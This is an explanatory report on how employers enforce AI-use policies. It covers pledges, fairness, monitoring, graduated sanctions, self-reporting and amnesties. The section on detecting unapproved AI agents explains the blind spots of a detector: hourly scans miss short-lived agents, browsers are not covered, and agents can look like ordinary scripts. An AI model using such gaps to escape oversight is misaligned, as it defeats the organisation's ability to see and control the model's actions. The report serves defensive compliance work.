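These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Employees who enjoy their jobs may rate their employer as fair and follow its rules, without either causing the other. Breaking a rule can also make employees see their employer as less fair, because someone who has just received a warning for using a banned chatbot has a new reason to call the process unfair.

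Surveys can also make sanctions look less important than they are. Suppose everyone at a company puts the chance of punishment for a violation between 0% and 2%. These beliefs differ too little to explain why some people break the rules and others don't, so a survey would find almost no link between expected punishment and behaviour, even if a 30% chance of punishment would stop nearly everyone. Most employers rarely punish AI violations, so a survey about AI rules could easily understate the effect of sanctions in this way.

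Tyler and Blader's results are therefore a good reason to treat staff fairly, which takes little effort and has other benefits, but they don't show that a company that does so could stop monitoring.

### Do signed pledges help?

Many employers ask staff to sign a statement that they have read the AI policy and will follow it. For years, behavioural scientists also advised on where the signature should go. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers.

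In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they had failed to reproduce the finding in several new experiments. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Customers in the data were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000, which is not how real people drive. The journal retracted the paper that year.

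The retraction removes the evidence for signing at the top rather than the bottom, but it doesn't show whether a pledge is better than none. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024). They asked 44 researchers to propose and select oaths, then had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game for real money. Each person saw one of 21 oaths or none.

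Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the share of tax that people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best. An employer that writes its own pledge is therefore guessing whether it will work, and would do better to test a few versions.

Players took the oath just before deciding how much tax to declare, while a new employee may sign an AI policy on the first day and not think about it again until a deadline a year later. The experiment supports using a short statement at the moment of decision much more than a signature on the first day. For example, a company could show such a statement when somebody uploads a document to a chatbot, and a lab could ask the author of a safety case to confirm that the team ran every test it lists.

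People see so many such messages that they may soon click through them without reading, and the tax game was too short to show whether this happens. A pledge also can't help someone who can't do their job without the banned tool. It only adds a lie to the violation, and perhaps makes that person more reluctant to report a problem.

### What makes an AI rule legitimate?

Giving staff a workable alternative has the broadest support. *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?* cites earlier research in which people broke rules because the rules stopped them from working efficiently. The surveys of AI use found the same complaint, and the German church raised payments just by making its letter easier to follow. Nobody has run a trial in which some employees get a good approved chatbot and others only a ban, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Part of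 the benefit would come from convenience rather than legitimacy, but a rule that people can't follow is hard to defend as fair.

Moderate evidence supports applying the rules equally to senior people. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues, 2018) found that public employees follow rules more when the rules are written down and their employer applies them consistently. It did not examine executives who exempt themselves from an AI policy. Still, most of the office staff in PagerDuty's survey thought their leaders got special treatment, which means many companies could apply their rules more equally. An AI lab has the same problem if it loosens its public safety commitments under commercial pressure while expecting researchers to keep theirs.

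Consulting staff has some experimental support, though not from workplaces. Luttmer and Singhal describe laboratory experiments in which students evaded less tax when they felt they had taken part in deciding how to spend it. Tax evasion is also lower in Swiss cantons where citizens vote directly on budgets, but those cantons may differ in other ways. Even if consultation doesn't make rules seem more legitimate, staff can tell the employer which rules will be impossible to follow before it adopts them.

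The evidence for giving reasons is the weakest of the four. Employees who get explanations tend to see their employer as fairer, but the tax letters that explained why people should pay mostly failed. Reasons may be more useful for AI rules, because these rules cover many situations their writers did not foresee. If employees know that uploading client files is banned to keep the client's plans secret, they can work out that typing in a summary is just as bad.

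## What do monitoring and punishment do inside a workplace?

Employees who think their employer is likely to catch and punish violations are somewhat more likely to follow its security rules, or at least to say they will. General surveillance of staff doesn't seem to help and may even be associated with slightly more rule-breaking. Employers can observe only part of what their staff do with AI, so they will often achieve more by removing the reason for a violation than by looking for violators. Small penalties can work if they increase with each repeat violation, but a small flat fine can make a violation more common.

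### Lessons from computer-security rules

Information-security policies, which cover things such as passwords, software and confidential files, are the most similar to AI policies among those that have been well studied. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies with a total of 10,547 observations. The studies measured how likely or how severe people thought punishment would be, and compared this with how well the same people followed the rules or intended to.

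| What people believed | Correlations combined | Average correlation with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Official punishment is likely | 33 | 0.33 |
| Official punishment is severe | 28 | 0.29 |
| Informal punishment, such as lost respect, is likely | 4 | 0.31 |
| Informal punishment is severe | 4 | 0.23 |
| Punishment comes quickly | 4 | 0.22 |

Beliefs about how likely punishment is account for about 11% of the differences in compliance between people (a correlation of 0.33, squared), and beliefs about how severe it would be account for about 8%. Both shares are modest and vary a lot. For likelihood, Trang and Brendel estimate that the middle 80% of true correlations runs from 0.11 to 0.56.

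Some of that variation depends on the country. The likelihood of punishment correlated with compliance at 0.56 in places such as China and South Korea, where people more readily accept unequal power, and at 0.29 in places such as the United States and Germany. The higher figure comes from only eight studies, but enforcement that works in a multinational's Seoul office may not work in its Berlin office.

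The severity of punishment predicted behaviour better for violations that were at least partly malicious (0.40), such as copying software illegally, than for those that were not (0.24), such as forgetting to log off. People who don't think they are doing harm may never consider the penalty. The likelihood of punishment showed no such difference. Most shadow AI use isn't malicious, so employers have another reason to focus on noticing violations rather than threatening harsher penalties.

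*Seeing the forest and the trees*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 25 studies, looked at a wider range of causes. It found that employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs were important for compliance, while rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link with it. Tyler and Blader's surveys of employees had similar results.

However, this comparison probably overstates the influence of attitudes, because many of these studies measure compliance by asking people what they intend to do. Someone who has just agreed that following the policy is a good idea will naturally say they intend to follow it, since the two questions are nearly the same. The chance of getting caught is a separate matter. An employee can also sincerely intend to keep client data out of chatbots and then paste some in an hour before a report is due.

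Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between the results of studies that used imaginary scenarios and those that asked about people's own conduct. This is only mildly reassuring, because the second kind usually relied on self-reports. The analysis also left out the effects of experiments, so it can't show that sanctions cause compliance. People who comply because they are conscientious may simply assume that violators get caught.

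### Does monitoring make people behave?

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of people whose work was or wasn't electronically monitored. Monitoring had no detectable relationship with performance (r = −0.01), but it was associated with slightly more stress (r = 0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (r = −0.10).

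Monitoring was also associated with slightly more "counterproductive work behaviour", which includes loafing, wasting the employer's resources and mistreating colleagues (a correlation of 0.09). If a company monitored half its staff, and half the staff overall often broke rules, that correlation would mean that about 54.5% of monitored staff often broke rules, compared with 45.5% of the others.

That result rests on 11 samples with 2,815 people. Only one sample came from a laboratory study, so monitoring may not have caused the difference. An employer with a theft problem, for example, is more likely to install cameras. Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the relationship varied between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.16 around the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less rule-breaking in nearly three settings out of ten.

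Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions and steal office equipment. In an experiment to test whether monitoring was the cause, they gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more when they got the chance.

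The researchers' explanation is that surveillance makes people feel less responsible for what they do. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. An employee who feels this way might reason that if the company objected to chatbots, its software would have blocked them.

Thiel and colleagues found that fair treatment weakened the effect. They varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less than those who didn't. The researchers don't claim that monitoring made well-treated participants more honest than unmonitored participants.

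Monitoring seems to reduce violations when it targets one specific act and leads directly to a response. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that it deterred theft by restaurant workers, and give the example of shop staff who know they will lose their jobs if a camera catches them stealing. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of electronic hand-washing monitors in hospitals because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour. Uploading a file to an unapproved chatbot is equally well defined, so the discouraging average that Siegel and colleagues report may not apply to an employer that monitors only for that.

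How the employer introduces monitoring affects how staff feel about it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found more positive attitudes where organisations monitored transparently and less invasively. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which merely explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. Staff who accept monitoring may still break rules, but they have less reason to evade the monitoring.

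A bank worried about client data could record every keystroke and look for anything suspicious, or it could announce that it checks uploads from work laptops to a published list of AI sites and explain who reads the alerts and what happens next. The evidence favours the second approach, although nobody seems to have tested the two against each other for AI rules.

### What an employer can see of AI use

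Even a company willing to monitor everything on its own systems would miss a lot. The possible sources of evidence have different blind spots.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Connections to known AI services | Which program made the connection, laptops on other networks, AI models running on the laptop itself |
| Software inventory | Installed AI products | Short scripts that need no installation, and whether anybody uses the product |
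| Scan of the laptop | Which program contacts an AI service, who runs it and whether it issues commands | Programs that finish between scans, software inside virtual machines, personal devices |
| Logs of approved AI tools | Who used the tool and, if the employer keeps them, the questions and files | Every unapproved tool |

Logs of approved AI tools can reveal the most about what staff told an AI, but they cover only the staff who used those tools. An employer that disciplines people based on these logs will mostly catch staff who had already switched to an approved tool, and will give everyone else a reason not to switch.

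Employers now have agents to look for as well as chatbots. *Detecting Shadow AI* deals with agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out on the user's computer, such as running commands or editing files. An employee can write one in a few dozen lines of code. Such an agent has no brand name or installer, so it won't appear in a list of installed software.

Security teams often catch unknown software by its behaviour, but AI agents behave much like ordinary programs. A script that contacts an AI service and then runs commands looks the same as one that contacts a software library and then runs commands. The paper calls such a pair "behavioural twins". A detector that relies only on behaviour must flag both or neither.

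A monitoring rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 laptops run an unapproved agent and another 300 run harmless scripts that behave the same way. If the rule flags all 350 and each alert leads to a stern message, six out of seven recipients will have done nothing wrong.

The study's detector, Agent Detector, avoids this by also checking which service a program connects to against a list of 184 entries for AI services. The researchers tested it five times on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary programs. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every harmless twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most runs.

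Its main weakness is that it scans only once an hour, while some connections can be identified for only one to five minutes after they begin. It detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan out of three. If each scan independently has that chance, such an agent has a 13% chance of escaping five scans and a 2% chance of escaping ten. A script that runs once for a minute will usually escape detection. Hourly scans are therefore much better at finding repeated use than one-time use. That suits most deployers, whose worst problem may be a small group of heavy users, but not a lab trying to prevent one serious breach.

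A scan also shows which tool someone used but not what they used it for. To protect privacy, Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, so a company with a rule about client data would know that an employee ran an unapproved agent but not whether the agent accessed a client's file. The scan doesn't cover web browsers either, which leaves ordinary chatbot sites to the company's network controls.

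*Detecting Shadow AI* argues that detection will matter more as agents start to build further tools. Its simple model is

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρA

X is the number of unapproved scripts and tools in the company. δ is the share that the company removes or staff abandon each month. φ is the share that can build new tools without a person, and each of those builds σ tools a month. A is the number of employees using agents, and each creates ρ tools a month.

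If σφ is larger than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents. For example, if existing tools create new ones at 10% a month and 5% disappear each month, the number of tools grows by 5% a month before counting any that employees add. If 15% disappear instead, the number eventually levels off, at ten per employee if everyone uses agents and creates one tool every two months. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured σ, but they show why a yearly clean-up could fall behind.

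### Making a violation harder, or pointless

An employer can also block a tool or supply a better one, neither of which requires it to catch anybody. In terms of the break-even rule, blocking adds an inconvenience c, so an employee breaks the rule only if

b − c > p × s

A good approved tool reduces b, the benefit of the violation.

Suppose an unapproved chatbot saves an employee $50 worth of effort and carries a 1% chance of a $400 sanction, so the expected sanction is $4. The company blocks the site, and getting around the block takes $20 worth of effort. The employee still gains $30, and because they now use their own phone, the expected sanction falls to almost nothing. If the company instead buys a tool that does nearly everything the chatbot does, the chatbot might be worth only an extra $3, which is less than the $4 expected sanction.

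*Detecting Shadow AI* also argues against blocking AI tools before the company knows which ones people use, because blocking pushes staff towards less visible channels. It cites a mathematical model of staff using their own AI tools, in which prohibition left about as much risk as ordinary baseline measures. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but the Melbourne survey also found plenty of risky uploading where employers had banned generative AI.

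Blocking works better when people can't easily get around it. An accountant can retype a paragraph into a phone but not a database of 200,000 customers, so blocking large uploads would stop some of the worst leaks, though it would miss most small ones. The block page can also display the rule when people are about to break it, which helps those who didn't know, especially if the page links to the approved tool.

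AI labs have the strongest reason to block violations rather than just detect them. A researcher can't train a frontier model on a personal laptop, so forbidden work is much harder to hide. When one violation could cause irreparable harm, preventing it with a sandbox is much better than finding it an hour later.

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice they must acknowledge and records the acknowledgment. Microsoft's comparable scans run silently by design. Unlike a company-wide email, the notice goes only to people who have used such a tool. But the researchers tested their detector on artificial programs, so the study doesn't show whether people stop using a tool after they click "OK".

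### When a fine becomes a price

Punishment can make a violation more common. The best-known example is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) for being more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

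Lateness roughly doubled in the centres with the fine but didn't rise in the others. When the centres ended the fine after about three months, parents kept coming late at the higher rate.

Economists call it crowding out when a payment or penalty weakens people's moral or social reasons for behaving well. Once the fine was in place, parents who came late were buying extra childcare at a good price rather than imposing on a teacher.

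Adding guilt to the break-even rule shows when this happens. Suppose people feel some guilt, g, when they break a rule, and it falls to h once there is a penalty. They obey if b < g without the penalty and if b < h + p × s with it, so the penalty backfires if p × s is smaller than g − h. If a parent's guilt about being late was equivalent to $10 and the fine reduces it to $2, then even a fine that the centre always collects must exceed $8 to deter lateness more than guilt alone did. A $3 fine lowers the total deterrent from $10 to $5.

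Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were late too often, including whether the centre would refuse to take their child. When the centre introduced only a small fine, they could conclude that nothing worse was coming. This could also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents had learned that the centre would put up with it.

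Either explanation should worry an employer that plans to charge people or departments a small fee for each violation of its AI policy. Managers could start treating the fee as the price of breaking the rule. Staff who had feared dismissal might also conclude from a mild official penalty that the rule wasn't serious.

The study doesn't show that all fines backfire, because it covered a few centres, tested one small fine and involved customers rather than employees. In the German church tax experiment, threatening audits did not significantly reduce payments from people who had previously paid in full. One difference is that the church threatened to enforce an existing legal duty, while the day-care centres began charging for something that had been free. An employer can reduce the danger by making clear that a fine is a punishment for wrongdoing and doesn't buy permission to repeat it.

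### Penalties that start small and grow

Graduated sanctions start small and increase for repeated or more serious violations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made them famous in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. Members usually faced only a light penalty for a first offence, even when cheating was tempting.

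On Ostrom's account, a light penalty shows the offender that somebody noticed and reassures everyone else that they aren't fools for obeying. It also allows for honest mistakes, emergencies, and people who have had a bad year. Punishing them harshly could turn mostly loyal members into resentful ones. The day-care fine lacked the escalation that should follow a light first penalty, because a parent paid the same 10 shekels the twentieth time as the first.

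Ostrom chose many of these communities because they had lasted. Their members often knew each other well and had usually helped to write the rules, which may be why graduated sanctions worked. Most companies are less close-knit than a fishing village, though a team of eight people may be as close.

Graduated sanctions also separate occasional violators of AI rules from habitual ones, so a company doesn't need to decide in advance who is careless and who is defiant. Suppose a company detects 10% of violations, responds to the first with a conversation and to the second with a written warning, and withdraws access to AI tools at the third. Someone who breaks the rule twice in a year has a 1% chance of receiving a written warning. Someone who breaks it every week, and continues despite the earlier sanctions, has a 90% chance of losing access within the year.

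Escalating penalties only work if the company detects enough violations. If it detects 1% of them instead of 10%, the weekly violator's chance of reaching the third step falls from 90% to about 1.5%. Nearly everyone the company catches will then look like a first offender and get only a friendly chat.

Penalties have to depend on how serious a violation is, as well as whether it is repeated. Someone who deliberately copies a patient database into a public chatbot shouldn't get a friendly conversation merely because it is their first violation. The policy can list a few acts that lead straight to a heavier penalty, as long as staff know which acts they are.

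### Why managers let violations pass

A penalty in a policy has little effect if managers won't apply it. Managers may avoid punishing an employee because it requires an unpleasant meeting and could lead a good employee to leave just before a deadline. They may have known about the violation themselves, or benefited from it. In interviews that Kenneth Butterfield, Linda Treviño and Gail Ball published in 1996, managers also worried about how the rest of the team would react to a punishment.

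Punishing someone becomes harder for a manager as the penalty grows, but the manager doesn't see the offence as any more serious. Suppose a policy requires dismissal for entering confidential data into an unapproved tool, and dismissal would cost an employee $50,000. If managers think that is absurd and dismiss only one in 200 of the violators they catch, the average loss is $250 per violator caught. If the penalty were instead a written warning that cost the employee $500, and managers gave it nine times out of ten, the average loss would be $450. The milder policy deters more, and it avoids dismissing one person for something that 199 others got away with.

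A penalty that managers rarely apply also tends to be unfair, because it will probably fall on someone the manager already disliked or whose case a senior executive noticed. Before adopting a policy, an employer can check whether managers would apply the penalty by giving them a few realistic cases and asking what they would do. If most of them wouldn't impose it, the company should lower the penalty or take the decision away from line managers.

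Central decisions are more consistent, but the people who make them know less about the circumstances. A compromise is to let managers handle first violations with a short standard form, as probation officers did in Hawaii, and send repeated or serious violations to a small panel. The panel should also handle violations by senior people, since few people want to discipline their own boss.

Senior staff need at least the same treatment as everyone else, and their penalties may have to rise with rank to have the same effect. A $500 penalty that would alarm a trainee is a minor expense for a partner. Announcing that one senior person was penalized could do more for the rule's credibility than another training module, although the evidence for that is only indirect.

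### What have employers punished?

KPMG Australia provides an unusually clear case of a senior person facing a penalty. News emerged in February 2026 that the firm had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in an internal training test about AI, and had made the partner retake it. The firm had caught more than two dozen staff using AI in internal tests since July 2025.

Other employers ended the working relationship without trying a lesser penalty first. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books didn't exist. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI and hadn't checked it. King Features, the syndicate that supplied the list, stopped working with the writer. The same year, the law firm Goldberg Segalla dismissed a partner after a court filing for the Chicago Housing Authority cited a case that ChatGPT had invented.

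All of these people got into trouble for cheating in a test or letting false material reach the public, not merely for opening an unapproved tool. Such cases are also the most likely to reach the press, so they are a poor guide to routine discipline. Almost none of the formal warnings that PagerDuty's respondents reported will make the news. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 concern a lab and raise different questions.

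An employee who follows the news could still reasonably conclude from the publicised cases that employers punish people whose AI use embarrasses the company. That is a good reason to check AI-generated text, such as a reading list, before publishing it, but not to stop pasting client contracts into a private chatbot account, where a mistake would probably never be discovered.

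## Does an amnesty or leniency for self-reporting help?

Leniency can persuade people to report their own violations, but mainly when staying silent looks risky or reporting gets them something they want. Many tax evaders and polluters have come forward when governments offered leniency, but much of what companies disclosed was minor, and one tax programme seems to have encouraged evasion. No employer appears to have published results from an amnesty for AI policy violations.

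A self-reporting discount is a standing rule that treats people who disclose a violation more leniently than people who get caught, whereas an amnesty lasts for a limited period. People know about the discount before they act, so it can affect whether they break the rule as well as whether they admit it. A surprise amnesty can't have encouraged anyone to break the rule, because nobody knew it was coming.

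### The price of confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the economic model of deterrence. Someone who has broken a rule can stay silent and face an expected penalty of p × s, the detection probability times the sanction. Or they can report themselves and pay a certain penalty, r. If they are indifferent to risk, they report when

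r ≤ p × s

If the chance of detection is 12.5% and the sanction is $400, staying silent costs a violator $50 on average, so people will report themselves if the penalty for doing so is at most $50. If the company sets that penalty at $50, anyone thinking of breaking the rule still expects to lose $50, whether or not they plan to confess, so the rule deters them as much as before. But the company no longer has to look for the people who report.

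The hypothetical company in the section on deterrence could investigate 20 violations a month, so each of its 160 violators faced a 12.5% risk. If 120 of them report themselves, five investigations are enough to keep the other 40 at the same risk. If the company still carries out all 20, each report raises the risk for those who stay silent, and the remaining 40 face a 50% risk, which makes silence cost them $200 each on average.

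Kaplow and Shavell point out that people who report also face less risk. Most people would rather lose $50 for certain than take a one-in-eight chance of losing $400, so a company could fine self-reporters slightly more than $50 and still receive reports. Self-reporting also lets the company repair the damage sooner. If an employee admits to having pasted a password into a chatbot, the company can change the password that day.

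The argument depends on setting r close to p × s. If a company permanently promises no penalty for confessing, an employee can break the rule, save $50 of effort, confess and keep the gain.

### Why a generous offer may attract nobody

If the company detects only one violation in 1,000, the expected penalty for staying silent is 40 cents, so the penalty for reporting can be at most 40 cents. No workplace can make it that small, because even a two-minute conversation with a manager is worse than losing 40 cents. A company that has rarely caught anyone therefore can't expect many reports just from promising not to punish people.

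Reporting has costs and benefits besides the official penalty. If k is the trouble and embarrassment of reporting and v is what the person gains from it, they report when

r + k ≤ p × s + v

Suppose the company drops the penalty for employees who report themselves to zero, but reporting still causes $30 worth of embarrassment, which is plausible given the experiments in which colleagues looked down on AI users. If the expected sanction for staying silent is 40 cents, the employee needs to gain at least $29.60 from reporting. Help with fixing a leak or permission to keep using the tool might be worth that much.

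For some employees, v is negative. Someone who uses an unapproved chatbot to save effort worth $50 a week loses $2,600 a year if they report it and the company blocks it. Staff will then report the tools they expect the company to approve and hide those they expect it to ban, which the company most needs to know about.

A company can also increase p, but this only brings in reports if the new checks can uncover past violations. If it starts keeping chatbot logs on 1 April and has none from March, a sensible violator will stop in April and not report what they did in March. The company then won't find out which client files its staff have already uploaded.

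### What happened after tax amnesties

Tax offices have an advantage here because bank accounts and old tax returns leave a trail for years. Twenty US states ran tax amnesties within about four years in the 1980s. New York collected a record $360 million, and Illinois collected an amount equal to 3.4% of its income tax collections, according to Leonard and Zeckhauser's *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy*. They judged that most of this money would probably have gone uncollected otherwise. The states also added people to their tax rolls, which made it easier to collect from them later.

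Some amnesties raise little money because few people take part. But people do come forward even when enforcement stays the same afterwards. The simple model can't explain this, since someone who wasn't afraid enough to pay last year has no new reason to pay now. Some may want a clear conscience, and a deadline may prompt others who had been putting it off.

Leonard and Zeckhauser also warn that amnesties can anger honest taxpayers, make the tax system look less legitimate and lead people to expect another amnesty. Participants in laboratory votes on whether to hold a tax amnesty generally disliked the idea, which suggests that the anger is real. At a company, employees who worked more slowly for a year to follow a policy might feel similar anger when colleagues are thanked for admitting that they ignored it.

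Amnesties appear to work better when tougher enforcement follows. *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) reports laboratory experiments in which compliance was higher after an amnesty combined with more enforcement than after more enforcement alone.

One possible reason is that an amnesty reduces the number of violators just before the new checks begin. With 200 violators, the hypothetical company's 20 investigations a month are too few to deter a violation worth $50. If an amnesty and a good approved tool persuade 50 of them to stop, the other 150 face a 13.3% risk and expect to lose $53, so they have reason to stop too. If only 30 stop, the other 170 expect to lose only $47 and will carry on. A fairly small difference in how many people take part could therefore determine whether an amnesty works.

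*Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* provides some support from real taxpayers. It describes a field experiment with the Dominican Republic's tax authority that varied what people who owed tax were told during an amnesty. Messages about deterrence were the most effective, and there was no sign that people paid less tax afterwards.

An amnesty can lose its benefit if people expect another one. Alm and Beck (1990), in *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, found that an amnesty can increase compliance if it makes people see paying taxes as normal and if they expect tougher enforcement with any later amnesty. It can reduce compliance if they expect another amnesty with lax enforcement. An employee who thinks the company will forgive everyone again next year has little reason to stop breaking the rules this year. A company that extends its deadline because few people came forward may therefore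 teach the rest to wait.

### Confessing only when it gets dangerous

The best evidence on lower penalties for self-reporting comes from offshore bank accounts. Many countries fine tax evaders less if they come forward. Langenmayr (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, argues theoretically that this leniency makes evasion more attractive but still increases tax revenue after administrative costs.

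Leniency for self-reporting makes evasion more attractive because people can wait and see how risky it turns out to be. Suppose an employee would gain $50 from a violation that carries a $400 sanction, but doesn't know how good the company's monitoring will become, and the chance of detection is equally likely to be 5% or 25%.

| Penalty for confessing | Cost if detection is 5% | Cost if detection is 25% | Average cost | Is a $50 violation worthwhile? |
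|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as if caught | $20 (stay silent) | $100 (stay silent) | $60 | No |
| $40 | $20 (stay silent) | $40 (confess) | $30 | Yes |
| $90 | $20 (stay silent) | $90 (confess) | $55 | No |

If the penalty for confessing is $40, the employee takes the risk of breaking the rule because they can confess cheaply if monitoring improves. At $90, confessing is still better than waiting if the chance of detection is 25%, but it costs too much for the employee to break the rule planning to confess later. Langenmayr's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) similarly recommends that governments consider raising the fine for voluntary disclosure when they expect detection to improve.

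The 2014 version of Langenmayr's paper describes how data from employees of foreign banks made offshore accounts more likely to be detected, and more people then disclosed voluntarily. Banks that these evaders didn't control held years of their records. An employer has comparable records only for AI use on its own systems.

*Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* tests whether leniency encourages evasion by studying the offshore disclosure programme that the United States introduced in 2009, and finds that the programme increased evasion. A single programme is limited evidence, particularly one that began during a financial crisis, when people had other reasons to move money, but the result is what the theory predicts.

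Langenmayr still recommends voluntary disclosure if the government mainly aims to maximise revenue after administrative costs. By October 2015, the IRS's offshore programmes had brought in $8 billion. An employer can't simply adopt this conclusion, because it doesn't collect revenue from violations of its AI policy. It gains information from each report and risks harm from each extra violation. The information is probably worth more than the harm for a minor rule that staff break all the time, but for a rule that protects patients' records, the harm from even a few extra violations could outweigh it.

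### Companies that report their own pollution

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that offers leniency to companies that report their own violations. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the agency waives or reduces civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit and corrects within 60 days.

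The discount applies to the part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was, which is separate from the part that takes back what the company saved by polluting. An employer could copy this distinction. An employee who admits to sending a client an unchecked AI-written report could escape a warning but still have to check the report, which uses up the time they saved. A lab team that admits to skipping a safety test would still have to run it before training continues.

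Companies mostly seem to use the policy for small violations. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others that had been caught. The disclosers tended to be large and to disclose reporting violations, such as missing paperwork, rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) reached a similar conclusion about what companies disclose.

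Part of the reason may be that companies have to find a violation before they can report it. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for leaks, producing 4 to 7 million data points. Companies may also find, or at least fear, that looking for a problem makes it easier for the regulator to discover. Not looking is then cheaper and safer. Similarly, a manager who never asks which AI tools the team uses has nothing to report, so leniency for self-reporting will do little unless checking is part of the manager's job.

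Researchers disagree about whether enforcement makes companies disclose more. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. The comparison of 551 disclosers with 551 other companies found no effect of inspections and enforcement. But its control group consisted entirely of companies whose violations had been discovered. Many of them had presumably been inspected, which would make it hard to see whether inspections also prompted disclosures. Short and Toffel's result is therefore more convincing, and it fits the theory that people confess when they think staying silent is risky.

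Employers care more about whether conduct improves after a confession than about the confession. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations tended to comply better afterwards. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's finding that companies that promise to police themselves have better records, but only under certain conditions. They were more likely to keep the promise if regulators generally watched them closely, and less likely if they had promised under a direct threat or already had a poor record.

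Pressuring employees may get them to confess without changing their behavior. A security team that tells one employee "admit it now or we'll open an investigation" will probably get an admission, but it shouldn't take this as a sign that the employee has changed. Regular checks on everyone, with lighter penalties for people who report themselves before the company contacts them, look more promising.

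### AI amnesties so far

Advisers have recommended AI amnesties since at least early 2025, but there is almost no evidence on whether they work. Almassian (2025) wrote in *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* that the smartest companies were launching them, but named no company and gave no results. The six recommended steps include training, faster approval of tools and better monitoring, but don't specify how employees would disclose their AI use, exactly what immunity they would get or when the offer would end.

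The Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* describes a more specific process. Employees fill in a short form naming the tool, who is responsible for it, where they use it, what data it handles, which decisions it influences and what controls exist. The company then sorts the tools by risk, so one that helps decide whom to hire gets more attention than one that tidies up meeting notes. *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* also argues that the records would help a company show US prosecutors that it takes compliance seriously. That may be a good reason to hold an amnesty, but good records don't show that the amnesty found most of the company's shadow AI.

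Errin O'Connor, the founder of the consultancy EPC Group, proposes an "Amnesty Audit" that also lasts 30 days. The chief executive or finance chief announces it in writing, because staff will notice who signs. Employees who come forward face no discipline and get credit for what they built. The company rebuilds the best tools on its own systems and puts each tool's creator in charge of it. O'Connor is trying to increase v in the formula above, which makes sense when detection is rare.

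O'Connor argues that an amnesty would not encourage more shadow AI, because staff will stop hiding things once honesty is good for their careers. This is more optimistic than the tax evidence, and EPC Group sells the kind of work that would follow an amnesty. But an employer, unlike a tax office, can approve what people confess to, so that it is no longer a violation. An AI amnesty could therefore work better than a tax amnesty if the rule was too strict. If the company has to keep the ban, the tax evidence is probably the better guide.

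Some employers may have held amnesties without publicising them. Lee writes in *Sunlight AI* that few organisations announce that they have reversed an AI ban, although hundreds are doing so in practice. Lee offers no evidence for "hundreds", but companies have a reason not to publicise an amnesty, since doing so would tell clients that enough staff had broken the rules to need one. If only companies whose amnesties succeeded talk about them, the published cases will look better than the typical one.

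### What an amnesty has to settle

Employees will read the terms of an amnesty looking for the catch. A hospital, bank or ministry could start from something like this:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Acts covered | Using an unapproved AI tool, or putting work data into one, before 1 March. This does not cover deliberate leaks, fraud or other crimes. |
| Closing date | 31 March. We will not extend it. |
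| Use of the information | We will use reports to repair damage and choose better tools. We will not use them in disciplinary decisions or performance reviews. |
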